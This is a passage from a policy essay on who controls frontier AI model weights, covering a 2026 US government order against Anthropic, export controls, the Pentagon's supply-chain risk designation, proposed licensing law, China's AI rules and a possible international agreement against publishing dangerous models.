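If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter could have made it take down the download page. By then, people around the world would have had three days to copy them. Anthropic could not have told Commerce who had copied them, and many of those people would have been outside the reach of American law.

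A government could still make a published model harder to use. It could order download sites to remove the file, ban American cloud companies from running it, or threaten businesses that build it into products. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For a very large model, the best chokepoint is probably rented servers, because most users need them to run it, though a state or a well-funded criminal group doesn't.

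It's less clear that the order was lawful. Anthropic's customers received answers, and no weights crossed a border, so calling their access an export of the model stretches the usual meaning of "export". Just Security argued that the administration could not impose compulsory licensing without a law authorizing it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the order before any court ruled on it.

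The order also had a commercial cost. *Model Panic*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that the government had revealed a "kill switch" for American AI and given Chinese open-weight developers a boost. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the withdrawal and advertised that customers anywhere could run it themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this and two other launches responses to the order. Nobody could have built a model in a day or two, but the order may have affected when and how the developers announced theirs. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models had grown from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models. Most of that growth must have come before June, so price and quality probably explain more of it than fear of Washington.

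### Who should have the final say

In June the government relied on Anthropic's ability to switch off its models, but in a separate dispute it treated the same kind of control as a threat. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

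A military customer has some reason to think so, because an army that plans an operation around a hosted model depends on a company that could change, restrict or turn off the model halfway through. The Pentagon would have the same worry about a supplier that could remotely disable its aircraft. But Anthropic had asked for limits on two uses, and nobody has reported that it ever sabotaged a model in service. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

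Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in October that export controls can keep AI companies in line, and he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). These positions are consistent if the government wants to decide for itself when AI is shut off. The Pentagon could avoid depending on a developer by holding its own copy of the weights, but the developer would lose control over that copy. An open-weight model would also make the Pentagon independent of the developer, but it would do the same for every other army.

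Neither a company nor a president seems well suited to decide alone. A company profits from releasing its models, and an administration may use its power against firms it dislikes. The Center for American Progress points out that under a secret system, an administration could also give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

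In November, Dario Amodei described such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and testing by outsiders, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Expensive tests would burden a small rival more than Anthropic. A law could reduce this advantage by applying only to the few companies that train models at the frontier, and by having an independent body choose and pay the evaluators.

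The plan's main strength for controlling weights is that evaluators could act early. The power to block training would let them prevent the theft of a dangerous model, which somebody could steal even if the developer never released it. Evaluators inside a company could also check the security of the weights before training began and find out whether the company follows its published security plan. The drawback is that they would have to judge a model before anyone could test it, and they would sometimes stop a harmless one.

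The Center for American Progress wants Congress to define and limit in law the president's power to restrict AI models. The president could restrict a model only temporarily and would have to disclose the decision. Courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The same protections would apply to restrictions on open-weight models. A temporary order works well for a hosted model, but it can only delay the release of an open-weight model, because the developer can publish the weights once the order expires.

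A restriction on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are very reluctant to let officials stop a publication in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is harder to make for model weights, which can be a trillion numbers that nobody can read, though researchers learn from studying them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system. In other areas of speech law, such protections include a short deadline for the decision, a duty on the government to justify a refusal, and quick review by a judge, none of which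 the letter of 12 June provided.

### China's rules

China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States does. Graylin and Rosenwasser list rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, on synthetic media from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023. Before a company offers a model to the Chinese public, it must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies had completed both steps for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine a company, suspend its service or blacklist it.

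Graylin and Rosenwasser use this record to rebut the claim that America can't regulate because China won't. Their rebuttal is fair for services, but the generative-AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and focus largely on content. They don't clearly cover a file that a company posts for foreigners to download. Whatever the regulator examined, its rules didn't stop Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3, despite that model's hacking skills. Z.AI seems to have decided on its own to delay publication so that security partners could test the model.

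Official policy in China favours open models. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and open weights help Chinese companies win foreign users who might not trust a service run from China. Beijing could change this policy quickly, since it licenses these companies' services and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, owns stakes in some leading AI firms. It might do this if a Chinese open-weight model enabled a serious attack inside China.

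### What one country can do alone

The United States can do most to stop the spread of models that only its own companies have. The strongest closed models are American, and until others can match them, outsiders can get one mainly by stealing it. A law that raised OpenAI's and Anthropic's security from roughly SL3 to SL4 would prevent much of that theft, whatever Chinese developers did. It would also be easier to defend politically than a ban on publishing weights, because it would take nothing away from people who use open models.

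A ban on publishing American weights would do little for safety while the best Chinese open-weight models are ahead of the American ones. Anyone who couldn't download Amazon's Ergo would download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, and American developers would lose users. The case for restriction would be stronger if an American company planned to publish a model well ahead of anything from China, because delaying its release would keep new abilities from attackers for a while.

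American controls on chips have not stopped Chinese firms from releasing increasingly capable models, according to Just Security, and those models are much harder to contain than physical goods. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that the controls even sped up China's progress by forcing its companies to build cheaper systems. The narrowing gap between the two countries doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

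The EU has leverage over foreign developers that want to do business in its market. A Chinese company that offers a model with systemic risk in Europe has the same duties as an American one, and stands to lose European business customers if it ignores those duties. But the EU has little leverage over a company that posts model weights online and earns nothing in Europe.

### An agreement not to spread dangerous models

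Only an agreement that included China could keep a dangerous AI ability out of public hands for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the task to keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Rival states already cooperate on that because any of them could be a victim. The paper calls on governments to track advanced chips and protect the weights of the most dangerous models.

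Graylin and Rosenwasser object that a commercial model is not like enriched uranium, which a state can physically contain. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but a thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, and no inspector could show that a country holds no secret copies. A treaty that banned states from possessing certain models would therefore be very hard to verify.

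A promise not to publish weights would be much easier to check, because anyone can see what a company has posted online. Few companies can train a model near the frontier, so few would have to keep the promise. Governments could limit the promise to models with abilities that threaten all of them, starting with help in making biological weapons. They would need shared tests to decide which models qualify, and a test that reveals a dangerous ability is itself sensitive. They would also need to trust each other's security, since a model that one country withholds but fails to protect could still end up online.

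The main weakness is that a single violation would be permanent. If a country breaks a limit on missiles, it can later destroy the extra ones, but it could not take back a published model. China would also give up more than the United States, because its companies compete by publishing and the leading American ones don't. China would probably want something in return, such as better access to chips or an assurance that Washington wouldn't cut off its use of American models. The 18 days in June would make that assurance harder to believe.
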